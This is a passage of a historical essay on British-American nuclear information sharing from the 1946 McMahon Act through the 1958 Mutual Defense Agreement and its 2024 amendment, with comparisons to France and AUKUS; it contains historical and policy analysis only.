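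This is weak evidence, because the conversation was private, McMahon had since died, and Churchill was using his words to accuse Attlee's government of letting a good agreement go. Churchill also read out a public statement by McMahon, which is more reliable but makes a weaker claim. In it McMahon said that "due to a series of unfortunate circumstances" his committee had not learned the nature of the wartime agreements when it framed the law, and that Congress might now rethink the situation. He did not say that he would have exempted Britain in 1946. By 1952 the Soviet Union had the bomb and Britain was about to test one, so the United States had less of a monopoly to protect.

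Congress knew that Britain had been a partner. A note in the Truman Library (1945) transcript records that congressional leaders were around Truman's desk, along with Attlee and King, when he read out the November declaration. Part of the Quebec Agreement had also leaked. On 30 October 1945 Raymond Blackburn, a British MP, told the Commons that a secret agreement made at Quebec gave the United States "a virtual monopoly" of industrial development, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Producing Atomic Bomb*. When reporters asked Truman about it the next day, he answered, "I don't think that is true," and described the three countries as equal partners who all knew how to make the bomb (Truman Library, 1945). He may have been ill-informed or protecting a secret, but his answer gave Congress little reason to investigate. In any case, the clause Blackburn described was the one most favourable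 to the United States.

The administration could have told McMahon more. Truman wrote to him about the bill on 1 February 1946 (Nonproarchive, *Pages 37-38 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. Confidential File*, 2023). The British were not eager for publicity either. Even in 1951, a minister told the Commons that the government had been reluctant to publish the agreement (Hansard, 1951).

The American administration knew throughout its talks with Attlee about the Hyde Park paper, the 1944 promise of full collaboration after the defeat of Japan. Stimson had Churchill's photograph of the paper by the end of July 1945. The break was therefore less accidental than it seems in an account quoted by the blog Daily Quiddity (2016). In that account, the American copy sat in a file marked "Tube Alloys", Stimson did not learn of the paper until after the war, and Groves doubted the British copy until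 the American one turned up. The American copy may well have been mislaid, but Stimson knew of the paper before the war ended.

The best test of Churchill's theory came on 12 May 1947, when the administration told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the Quebec Agreement. The committee was furious that Britain had a veto on using the bomb, and Truman came under intense pressure to remove it. This reaction suggests that earlier disclosure could have started a fight over the veto instead of winning Britain an exemption, although the committee might have been calmer in early 1946, before relations with the Soviet Union had deteriorated so far.

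An exemption would only have given Truman permission to share. In a June 1946 cable, Attlee complained that Truman's government would neither make a new agreement nor proceed on the basis of the old ones. This contradicts what he told the Commons in 1954, when he said he believed the American administration had been "fully prepared" to carry out the agreements until the Senate prevented it. A better-informed Congress might have left the president more discretion, and British scientists might then have received more research. But Truman had already refused to help with a plutonium plant, so Britain would probably still have had to design its own.

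## What did twelve years of restricted sharing produce?

Five months after Truman signed the McMahon Act, Britain secretly decided to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in 1952 and its first hydrogen bombs in 1957, the year before Congress lifted most of the restrictions. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The Act therefore didn't stop either country from building the bomb, but it may have slowed Britain down and kept some later American work from Soviet spies.

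### Why Britain built its own bomb

On 8 January 1947, at the only meeting of a committee called GEN 163, Attlee and a few other ministers decided to build a British atomic bomb. They knew that Britain could not afford the project. According to History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), the absence of the ministers in charge of spending was no coincidence.

Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, won the argument. Brown quotes him as saying that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". His better-known line, that the bomb needed "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", comes from an official's recollection, which the BBC broadcast in 1982. The minutes record Bevin's views in milder terms. Attlee had already said in December 1946 that his main interest was international control, but that Britain would not accept an American monopoly if control failed, according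 to committee minutes cited in Holmes (2016), *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*.

National pride probably explains less of this than Bevin's remark suggests. NATO would not exist for another two years, so the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Britain. A British Academy discussion of the official case for the British bomb finds hardly a trace, at any stage, of the idea that a great nation should never rely on others.

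The McMahon Act of 1946 was only part of the reason Britain built its own bomb. Brown dates British contingency planning for plutonium production to September 1945, and Gowing (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, puts the planned output at enough for 15 bombs a year. When Churchill told the Commons in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, nobody challenged him. Britain would probably have built the bomb even under a more generous law. But it would have had American help, and the United States could have asked for some say over the programme in return.

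### Uranium for information

Britain had one thing the Americans needed, uranium ore. The partners had agreed in July 1946 to split new ore equally, which gave Britain far more than it could use because it had no large reactors yet. The American plants were running short. By late 1947 Britain held about 3,200 tons, more than the American programme needed in a year.

The British first tried to get information without trading ore for it. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes a visit by the diplomat Roger Makins to Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, in early 1947. Makins suggested two ways round the Act. The Americans could hand over what the partners had learned before the Act became law, or they could treat atomic bomb data as part of the ordinary exchange of defence information. Acheson refused both. He then asked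 whether Britain might give up its right of consent to use of the bomb, and Makins saw no objection if that was part of a larger settlement.

Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, who had learned that May about the ore split and the British veto, wanted Britain to give up its Congo ore in return for financial aid. The threat was serious because Britain badly needed the money and the Marshall Plan for European recovery was about to come before Congress. In December Robert Lovett, Acheson's successor, told the Combined Policy Committee that Washington had brought the atomic talks forward to keep the subject out of the debate on the plan, according to minutes from the Office of the Historian.

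Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the British negotiators had arrived under Cabinet instructions not to ship any of their stockpile. Midway through the talks they went home to consult, and they came back ready to agree. The partners recorded the modus vivendi in their committee's minutes on 7 January 1948. Its text, printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I*, cancelled nearly all the wartime agreements.

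| Subject | Before | After January 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| New ore from the Congo | Equal split | All to the United States for two years |
| British ore stockpile | Britain kept it | Britain would cover American shortfalls from its surplus |
| Use of the bomb | Each needed the other's consent | No provision |
| Giving secrets to other countries | Each needed the other's consent | Each had to consult the others first |
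| Technical information | Quebec rules on paper, little exchange in practice | Nine agreed areas, within each country's laws |

Britain was freed from the Quebec clause that had let the president decide its share of any commercial benefits. Its gains on information were much smaller. One of the nine areas covered the design of natural uranium reactors whose power would be used, but none covered weapon design. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, warned at the signing meeting that the areas were broad headings and that officials would have to check each topic within them against the law.

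Lovett told Congress that the exchange looked "heavily loaded in our favor". He had reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to win suspicious legislators' support for the deal, but Arneson later confirmed in an internal government paper that the United States consistently got most of the ore and shared less information than Britain wanted. In 1948 the commission authorised the metallurgist Cyril Smith to discuss plutonium metal on a visit to Britain, then withdrew permission after critics in Washington objected that this would help the British make weapons. Hewlett and Duncan link the affair to a breakdown of cooperation.

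The bargain defined what Britain would give more precisely than what it would receive. Every quarter, the partners would compare American ore reserves with an agreed minimum and earmark British ore to cover any deficit. But nobody had to measure how much information Britain received, and Britain had no right to hold back ore if it received too little. Britain's economy depended on American aid, so it may not have been able to get better terms.

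Britain soon felt the loss of its right of consent. In the summer of 1948, during the Berlin airlift, American bombers that could potentially carry atomic weapons moved to British bases with no explicit rule about their use. Attlee flew to Washington in 1950 after Truman made a casual remark about atomic weapons during the Korean War. Truman assured him that he had not authorised their use, but Acheson, by then secretary of state, stopped the president from promising to seek British consent. According to a US State Department staff study (1952), the modus vivendi had no language on the subject.

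### Fuchs and the end of the talks

American officials were already reconsidering their policy when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The test weakened the case for secrecy because the main adversary now had the weapon. Britain pressed for complete collaboration, and that autumn the two governments discussed a joint programme in which the United States would do most of the production and Britain would receive some of the finished bombs.

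In February 1950 the British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs after he confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had been on the wartime mission to Los Alamos and by then headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. Acheson wrote that the talks went back to "square one" and stayed in a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office. Brown thinks a joint programme was unlikely anyway, because the Americans had already got what they wanted from the modus vivendi.

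Two more cases made things worse. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked in Canada and at Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union in autumn 1950. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected in 1951. Maclean had served as a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, helped to draft the modus vivendi, and officially told the State Department in March 1948 that Britain was developing atomic weapons.

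Fuchs's most damaging material came from wartime Los Alamos, including information on the plutonium bomb that helps explain the successful Soviet test in 1949. He left the laboratory in June 1946, before the McMahon Act became law, so the Act could not have protected what he learned there. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb, so leaks of this kind did not come only from allies.

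But the Act did protect later work. In spring 1948 the Americans tested new designs in the Pacific that made better use of scarce plutonium and uranium. If they had shared these designs with Harwell, Fuchs would very likely have seen them, since he was also advising on the British bomb. The Act also kept weapon designs from Maclean, though he could report ore figures that Soviet analysts might use to estimate American production. These two cases are the best evidence that the restriction worked, although Congress was partly lucky, because nobody in Washington knew that either man was a spy when it passed the law.

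Fuchs was in prison by the time American scientists found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, but undiscovered spies remained a danger, and nobody knew how many there were. Holmes argues that the British tightened their security partly to convince the Americans that Britain would keep their secrets safe. Refusing to share therefore gave Washington some influence over how Britain vetted its staff, as long as the British believed that better security might one day earn them better access.

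### Partial openings

Congress first loosened the Act in October 1951. An amendment let the commission share some Restricted Data on processing ore, running reactors and producing fissionable material, if the president approved and Congress had time to object. The Act still barred sharing weapon designs. Churchill returned to office that month and expected to get more for Britain. He went to Washington in January 1952 hoping to shame Truman's government into giving Britain what he considered its reasonable share, but came home with nothing tangible.

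The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 went further by letting the United States tell allies about a weapon's external characteristics, including its size, weight, shape, yield and effects, but not the important details of its nuclear parts. This information could help an ally plan how to carry an American bomb or defend against a Soviet one, but not build its own. In June 1955 Britain and the United States signed two agreements under the new law, one on civil uses of atomic energy and one on defence.

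Officials could still decline to share under the more permissive law. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought the original Act unreasonable towards America's NATO allies. But Brown writes that Britain gained little, partly because Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs and later head of the commission, was less willing to share than the president.

Britain meanwhile kept developing its own nuclear weapons. It exploded its first atomic bomb off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia in October 1952, but the United States tested a thermonuclear device, the basis of the hydrogen bomb, a month later. Churchill's government decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too. Britain's first attempts, in May and June 1957, fell short of a megaton (the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), but a test in November exceeded it.

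Military planning became easier to share once Britain had something to contribute. In summer 1956, as British bombers with a few atomic bombs came into service, the US Air Force decided to show the Royal Air Force some of its targeting plans. The two governments also tentatively agreed to base American Thor missiles in Britain. Negotiations stopped that autumn when Britain and France defied American wishes and attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The talks resumed early in 1957. This interruption involved no change in the law and lasted only months, whereas the 1946 Act restricted sharing for years after the spy scare that had helped to shape it.

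### Time, money and duplicated work

Makins had told Acheson that Britain could do without American data, but that having it would save time, money and effort. US State Department notes of what appears to be the same conversation also record his view that the British already knew as much as the Americans about building and detonating bombs. That is plausible, given British wartime work at Los Alamos. Britain's main gap was in making plutonium.

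According to Gowing's history, at the end of 1946 the British government asked a team in Canada, led by the chemist Robert Spence, to invent an industrial process for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Spence had a dozen chemists and engineers, five assistants and four fuel rods from an American reactor. The rods yielded 20 milligrams of plutonium, about enough to cover a pinhead. The team finished on time, in September 1947, but the engineers then had to design a factory from work done in test tubes. If the process failed, they expected radiation to keep them from entering the plant to repair it.

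By summer 1949 the research was six to twelve months behind the engineers' schedule. A pilot plant at Chalk River in Canada was a year late, and Christopher Hinton, who was building the British factories, feared he would miss his deadline of March 1952. The pilot plant's first run with radioactive fuel that June suggested that Spence's process would work. Hinton's factory at Windscale, in north-west England, met the deadline, producing its first piece of plutonium on 31 March 1952. But his schedule assumed he would have no American plant designs, so meeting it does not show that the Act caused no delay. American designs might well have saved a year or more, though there is no way to check.

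Canada provided part of what Britain needed after the Act stopped American help. Canada's reactor was Britain's only source of plutonium for further research, and Canadian plutonium let metallurgists begin preparing the core of Britain's first bomb before Windscale could supply any.

The British bomb project had cost roughly £100 million by the time Churchill returned to office, and much of that spending was hidden from Parliament. Only a fraction of it was duplication, since Britain would have needed reactors and factories even with American blueprints. The test site is a clearer case of duplication. In November 1949 Britain formally asked to test its bomb with the Americans, who took so long to reply that Britain surveyed sites in Canada and then mounted its own expedition to Australia.

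Leonard Owen, a senior engineer on the British project, called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made the British think for themselves, as the UK Defence Journal records. He may not be a neutral judge of whether they needed American help, since he succeeded without it. But there was some technical benefit, because Spence's team used solvents to separate plutonium continuously, a more promising method for large plants than the one the Americans had used during the war.

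The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had a different reason for discouraging this effort. They expected Britain to be an ally in any future war, but argued in 1947 that British plants would be closer to the enemy and would tie up uranium ore. They thought it would be better to turn all the ore into bomb material and make it available to the United States and its allies in an emergency. This argument had some force while bombs and uranium were scarce. It would have been more persuasive to Britain if the United States had firmly promised bombs in return, but even the talks of 1949 ended without such a promise. By the mid-1950s the Americans had a large stockpile and Britain was making its own weapons, so withholding designs mainly forced an ally to spend money repeating American work.

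## What restored nuclear sharing in 1958, and what has kept it going?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. Nine months later Congress allowed the president to share weapon designs with Britain, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defense Agreement, which is still in force.

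Sputnik explains the timing of the decision to resume nuclear sharing better than the decision itself. Eisenhower already thought the old restrictions unreasonable, Britain had atomic bombs in service and was testing hydrogen bombs, and the two governments had repaired their relationship after Suez. But Eisenhower needed Congress to change the law, and legislators were probably more willing to do so after such a public Soviet success.

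### From Sputnik to a new law

Harold Macmillan, who had become prime minister in January 1957, wrote to Eisenhower within about a week of the launch to propose that they pool their efforts. At almost the same time, one of the plutonium reactors at Windscale caught fire. Macmillan played the accident down, partly because he feared that a full account would alarm Congress and prevent Britain from getting the secrets he hoped to obtain.

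The two leaders met in Washington from 23 to 25 October. According to the National Security Archive, Macmillan was determined to "stay in the nuclear club", and American officials rightly believed that Britain wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union even if the United States did not come to its aid. Eisenhower was therefore offering to help an ally protect itself in case the United States let it down.

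Eisenhower and Macmillan's joint statement, the *Declaration of Common Purpose by the President and the Prime Minister* (1957, American Presidency Project), called national self-sufficiency out of date. In it, Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that scientists and engineers from Britain, the United States "and other friendly countries" could work closely together. Unlike Roosevelt's promises at Quebec and Hyde Park, this one was public, and it committed Eisenhower only to request a change that Congress alone could make.

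They also set up two study groups. Donald Quarles of the US Defense Department and Sir Richard Powell of the British Ministry of Defence led the one on missiles and other military questions. The heads of the two countries' atomic energy bodies, Lewis Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, led the one on nuclear cooperation, so Strauss had to work out how to share after long being reluctant to do so.

Eisenhower still meant to keep a few atomic secrets back. He told Macmillan that about four applications of atomic energy were so secret that very few people in the US government knew of them. He did not think the two countries could pool these until they were sure the Soviets also knew about them. He thought the Soviets already knew about two.

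Congress worked on the bill for much of the first half of 1958. In June the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told Macmillan that the committee's amendments were satisfactory, though not quite what the administration had wanted. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records him saying that British and American experts had started talking before the bill passed because time was short. Both governments were in a hurry partly because they were under pressure to stop nuclear testing. Macmillan was reluctant to stop until Britain had either finished its tests or obtained American data that would make some of them unnecessary.

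The amendment became law on 2 July, according to the US Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958), and the governments signed their agreement the next day. Congress normally had 60 days in session to block such an agreement, but legislators had shortened the period to 30 for the rest of that Congress. They raised no objection, and the agreement came into force on 4 August.

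### The "substantial progress" test

Even as amended, the US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) still forbids, in Section 141, exchanging Restricted Data with other countries except as Section 144 allows, and Section 144 permits different exchanges with different allies.

| Part of Section 144 | What the United States may share | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 144a | Information on civil reactors, producing nuclear material, and health and safety | A country with a cooperation agreement |
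| 144b | Information needed for defence planning, training, assessing enemies and fitting weapons to aircraft or missiles | An ally, or an alliance such as NATO, that contributes substantially to mutual defence |
| 144c(1) | Information that improves the ally's own ability to design and make nuclear weapons | An ally that contributes substantially and has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons |
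| 144c(2) | Research and designs for military reactors, including those in submarines | An ally that contributes substantially; it needs no weapons of its own |

To share weapon designs under Section 144c, the president must also find that doing so will promote American defence and "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to it. In *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*, Eisenhower (1958) noted Britain's progress and made this finding on 3 July, the day his officials asked for it.

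The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained in its report on the bill that, to have made "substantial progress", an ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, with its own laboratories, factories and test site. Theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions would not be enough. In 1958 Britain was the only ally that came close.

The entry test made sense because giving designs to a country that already makes nuclear weapons does not add to the number of nuclear powers, and such a country may have something to offer in return. A test based on an ally's own ability could also work for AI. But the 1958 rule created an awkward incentive, because an ally had to build bombs without American help to qualify for that help. Critics argued that the arrangement encouraged other countries to follow Britain. France, the obvious candidate, is poor evidence for this, because by 1954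 it had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, and in April 1958, before the law changed, it set a date for its first nuclear test.

### What the scientists learned from each other

Even with the agreement in force, American scientists needed permission for each round of disclosure. On 19 August Eisenhower's officials sent him a list of what they wanted to tell the British, and he approved it two days later. The first meetings took place in Washington from 27 to 29 August. In *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, Vance (1958) reported that the Americans had stayed within the approved limits, while the British had gone further and described the general state of their programme and what they still needed.

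According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1958), the Americans described weapons that were in production or soon would be, including their size, weight, yield, electrical design and the amount of nuclear material in each. The British gave similar information about their own weapons, then described two small and rather sophisticated fission devices, one of which they had already tested. The commission concluded that Britain was advanced in both fission and hydrogen weapons, and that some of its advances would probably benefit the United States.

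At a second meeting, in Albuquerque from 15 to 17 September, the Americans handed over blueprints and material specifications for several warheads. The British provided similar information on their own designs, including a 2,200-pound hydrogen bomb. The Americans could now judge how far behind Britain was. British scientists had tested two-stage hydrogen devices, in which radiation from a fission explosion compresses a second stage, and had reached about the level the United States had in 1954–55. In another area, which censors have blacked out, the British knew as much as the Americans had in 1956, or somewhat more. They had also developed a neutron source outside the bomb's core to start the chain reaction.

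The commission had some reason to flatter the British, since it was reporting to the congressional committee that had just approved the exchange. But it also told the committee that it wanted to adopt only particular British ideas, not any complete British weapon. Britain seems to have had more to gain from the exchange, and within a few years it was manufacturing its own version of an American hydrogen bomb, the Mark 28, altered to meet British safety rules.

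The exchange soon went beyond designs. Two scientists from Los Alamos watched a large British test at Christmas Island in the Pacific that September, and the commission invited British observers to Nevada in October. At a meeting later that month, the two countries compared intelligence on Soviet nuclear weapons, shortly before talks with the Soviet Union opened in Geneva.

### What the agreement covers

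Under Article II of the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations, 1959), the two countries decide together what information each needs for purposes such as defence planning, training and assessing enemies. If information would help the other country design or make weapons, the country that holds it decides, after consulting its partner, whether the partner needs it. Under Article I, the supplier must always judge that sharing will help its own defence without unreasonable risk. So although the agreement provides that each country "will" share, it sets no minimum amount, and either government can lawfully refuse a particular request.

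Article III let an American company sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant, with the information needed to build and run it, and promised enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years. Britain used the plant in HMS *Dreadnought*, its first nuclear submarine. The purchase gave British engineers a working design to learn from. Britain agreed to cover any claims against the United States for damage the plant caused after it left American territory.

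Other articles protect the supplier:

- Neither country may transfer a complete atomic weapon under the agreement.
- The recipient may use what it gets only for defence plans in both countries' interests.
- The third-party rule applies, unless the supplier has said that it already gave the other country the same information.
- If the recipient makes an invention based on shared secrets, it must transfer the rights in the supplier's own country and grant the supplier's government free use of it elsewhere.

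The patent rule let American officials benefit from British improvements on American designs. The third-party rule is narrower than the Quebec clause, which also covered each partner's own discoveries.

In May 1959 Britain and the United States added Article III bis, on materials and equipment. The current text, compiled in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024), covers non-nuclear parts for weapons, as well as enriched uranium and other nuclear material for British weapons and military reactors. It also provides for Britain to send materials to the United States. In the 1960s and 1970s Britain supplied several tonnes of plutonium and received enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons.

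### Why France got less

France had no bomb in 1958, so it could not receive weapon designs under Section 144c. But it also wanted a submarine reactor, which the law allowed Eisenhower to share with an ally that had no weapons. According to the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the White House* (1959), American officials did not trust French security until France agreed to run the project through its armed forces instead of its atomic energy commission. Senator Clinton Anderson, who sat on the congressional committee, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, remained obstacles. Rickover considered the nuclear submarine America's last major secret and did not want to share it.

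Then France withdrew its Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. The paper noted that the withdrawal did not legally bar the sale but would increase the committee's distrust. According to the Office of the Historian, France got a smaller deal in May 1959, which provided enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor but no American reactor.

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960. The next year it signed an agreement with the United States under Section 144b, which covered training and defence planning. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961), the chairman compared the agreement to those the United States had with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had nuclear weapons. The French agreement ruled out transferring weapons, their non-nuclear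 parts or nuclear material. President Kennedy asked Congress to approve it quickly because of the crisis over Berlin.

More French tests did not change American policy for the rest of the decade. According to an agency report carried by DefenceTalk, three presidents refused nuclear cooperation with France because they worried about President de Gaulle's foreign policy and feared that his programme might lead Germany to seek nuclear weapons. The progress test was a minimum requirement, so a president could still refuse an ally that might meet it.

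President Nixon changed course in 1970 and chose to help the French nuclear programme, according to Bruno Tertrais's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* in WMD Junction. He could not stop the programme, and helping it would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union and give Washington more information about French forces. The State Department's *Meeting with Minister Galley* (1973) lists six areas of cooperation that the two countries' defence ministers were discussing by September 1973, including missile analysis, underground testing, devices to help missiles get past Soviet defences, and "negative guidance" on warheads.

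Negative guidance was a way round the law. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, without supplying a design. One memorandum in the Wilson Center Digital Archive mentions an agreement to do this for the trigger of a French warhead. Even a simple "no" could save France a costly experiment, so it is hard to see this as anything but help with weapon design. Tertrais writes that some of the cooperation may have violated the spirit of the Atomic Energy Act and perhaps its letter. When the American scholar Richard Ullman disclosed the cooperation in 1989, the White House replied that it had been entirely consistent with the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*.

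The secret programme outlasted Nixon. In 1976 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, urged President Ford to review it. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told Ford to hold the review for his own protection, but said he was already "pretty well committed to the policy", as summaries in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976* show. A 1985 amendment to the 1961 agreement gave the arrangement a clearer legal basis by allowing cooperation on safety and security. Reagan told Congress that the amendment did not permit the transfer of weapons or nuclear components. Tertrais says that most of the nuclear cooperation, as opposed to work on missiles, came well after 1975 and that the 1985 agreement broadened it. Washington could therefore secretly help an ally it had officially turned away, but the help remained narrower than what Britain received openly.

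### What has kept the exchange going

Congress's consent made the British arrangement harder to attack than the wartime one. Legislators had written the law and could reject each agreement made under it, so they had less reason to feel deceived than in 1947. The law also let later presidents share without asking Congress for a new statute.

But the exchange could stall even while the agreement was in force. Frank Panton, a British official who had worked on atomic intelligence in Washington, recalled that presidents made no new findings between 1965 and 1971 or 1972. During those years discussions stopped or stayed within what earlier findings allowed. They revived around the time Britain was starting work on Chevaline, a major upgrade of its nuclear missiles. This suggests that the exchange depended partly on Britain having current work to discuss.

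Specialists carried out most of the exchange. After the first meetings, the two sides set up joint working groups on subjects such as weapon electronics, high explosives and plutonium manufacture. Officials reviewed the groups' progress at regular "stocktake" meetings, the second in October 1959. The groups gave scientists in each country colleagues in the other who knew their work and could explain to their own governments why it was useful. Informal contacts had existed even under the McMahon Act, but now the scientists could legally compare results and identify new subjects for the president to approve.

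Britain's purchases of American missiles tied the two countries together more firmly. Britain bought the missiles under separate agreements, but they would have been of little use without warheads, which it developed with help from the 1958 exchange. In 1960 Macmillan gave up a British missile and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile for bombers. Kennedy's administration cancelled Skybolt in 1962 after disappointing tests and rising costs, which left Britain without a successor to its existing bombs. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December and persuaded him to sell Britain Polaris, a missile launched from submarines, instead. The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement in April 1963.

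Britain built the submarines and the warheads, and assigned the force to NATO except when it decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms, but de Gaulle refused in January 1963, preferring to develop French missiles. Margaret Thatcher's government later extended the British arrangement to Trident, the successor to Polaris, and Britain now draws its missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy.

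The Skybolt missile illustrates the risk of depending on an ally. The United States cancelled it for its own reasons and did not intend to end the alliance, yet Britain's plans collapsed. Britain recovered within weeks because Kennedy did not want a public break with Macmillan. The Americans also had a practical reason to cooperate, because their Polaris submarines had used a base at Holy Loch in Scotland since 1961.

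Such projects last for decades, so the two countries nearly always have one under way that both would find awkward to abandon. Kuramitsu (2024), in *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*, quotes the head of the American nuclear weapons agency as saying that its new W93 warhead programme and Britain's replacement warhead, Astraea, were "closely aligned". A break would still harm Britain far more than the United States. The United States would lose a useful partner, while Britain would have to redesign much of its nuclear force or give it up.

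The governments also had to renew Article III bis of the agreement, which had an expiry date, though information sharing continued without renewal. They extended the article every ten years, according to a 2004 British memorandum reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Renewal let them update the terms. In 2014, for instance, they replaced the provision for a single submarine plant with one that covered any plant (UK government text). There is little sign that renewal led either side to reconsider the agreement itself. A minister told Parliament in 1990 that the amendments had generally served to extend it (Hansard).

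### What changed in 2024

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), which the two governments signed on 25 July 2024, deleted the words "prior to December 31, 2024" from Article III bis, which covers materials and equipment, and made several other changes. Most of the agreement already had no expiry date, though news reports often described the amendment as making the agreement permanent. The amendment came into force on 14 November, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

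| Subject | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article II) | Either country could withdraw at fixed intervals on one year's notice | No change |
| Naval propulsion (Article III) | The United States could supply Britain | Either country can supply the other |
| Materials and equipment (Article III bis) | Authority to transfer them ended on 31 December 2024 | No expiry date |
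| Secrets already shared, if the whole agreement ends | The article on termination did not mention them | Both countries must go on protecting them |

Under the original terms, either country could end information sharing after ten years and then every five years after that. Counting from August 1958, the next opportunity would be in August 2028. A government would have to give a year's notice, which gives the other country time to adjust. The rest of the agreement ends only if both governments agree, so information sharing is the easiest part to end formally.

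Removing the expiry date means that American officials no longer need a new amendment every ten years to keep supplying Britain, but it does not guarantee that Britain will receive anything. Under Article III bis, the United States "shall transfer" enriched uranium, but only in such quantities, at such times and on such terms "as may be agreed". If the governments cannot agree, no court or arbitrator can decide for them, because the amendment commits them to settling disputes by consultation alone.

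The amended propulsion article reflects Britain's current role as a designer of its own naval reactors, whereas the 1958 text covered Britain only as a buyer. Britain also no longer has to cover American liabilities. Instead, each country gives up most claims against the other over anything it receives.

A supplier can't take back secrets it has shared, so the new clause on termination would still bind Britain and the United States if the agreement ended. Each would have to guard what it had received, use it only for agreed defence purposes and not pass it to other countries without consent. This promise may make sharing easier, although each government would have to trust the other to keep it after a serious quarrel.

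### Submarines for Australia

In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. Britain could not freely share its reactor technology with Australia, because much of it derives from the plant Britain bought under the 1958 agreement, and Britain needs American consent to share American information. The three governments therefore made a separate agreement on exchanging naval propulsion information (Stewart 2022, *UK/Australia/USA*).

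A broader agreement followed in August 2024. It allows Britain and the United States to give Australia reactors and nuclear fuel as complete, sealed power units. It also requires Australia to cover their liability for nuclear risks, much as Britain once did for the United States. Australia plans to buy American submarines first and then build a new class with Britain.

Australia has no nuclear weapons and has promised not to acquire them, so it could never pass the test for weapon designs, but American law sets no such test for military reactors. The difference between Australia's case and France's in 1959 is therefore mainly political. Washington now wants more allied submarines in the Pacific to deter China, and it has shared intelligence with Australia for decades. Kuramitsu reports that David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group critical of nuclear weapons,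 told the *Financial Times* that the 2024 amendment to the British agreement "locks in cooperation over AUKUS". The amendment's new two-way wording on propulsion should also help the British and American navies collaborate on the Australian project.

### Dependence, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Parliament

British critics have long complained that a deterrent built with American help is not truly independent. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says that cooperation has cut costs significantly while leaving Britain with an "operationally independent" deterrent. Both views can be right, because a British prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but Britain could not easily maintain its missiles for long without American support. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, concluded that the force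 would probably last for months rather than years if the United States withdrew all cooperation. Tertrais considers France more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. That independence required France to develop its own missiles as well as its own warheads.

Some American officials worried instead about American independence. The National Security Archive quotes Dean Rusk, secretary of state in the 1960s, on the danger that Britain would "move in on our independence". Close cooperation gives the weaker partner reasons to ask for a say in the stronger one's decisions, though Britain never regained its wartime veto over American use of the bomb.

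A second criticism concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In September 2024 seven MPs called for a debate because they believed that extending the agreement would violate both countries' obligations under the treaty. The Ministry of Defence answered that the agreement doesn't transfer nuclear weapons or control over them. This is a good answer to Article I, which bans such transfers to anyone. Article I also bans helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but the treaty recognises Britain as a nuclear-weapon state. The Ministry's answer doesn't address Article VI, which requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. An open-ended arrangement for maintaining and replacing warheads is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that article, although it doesn't stop either government from negotiating.

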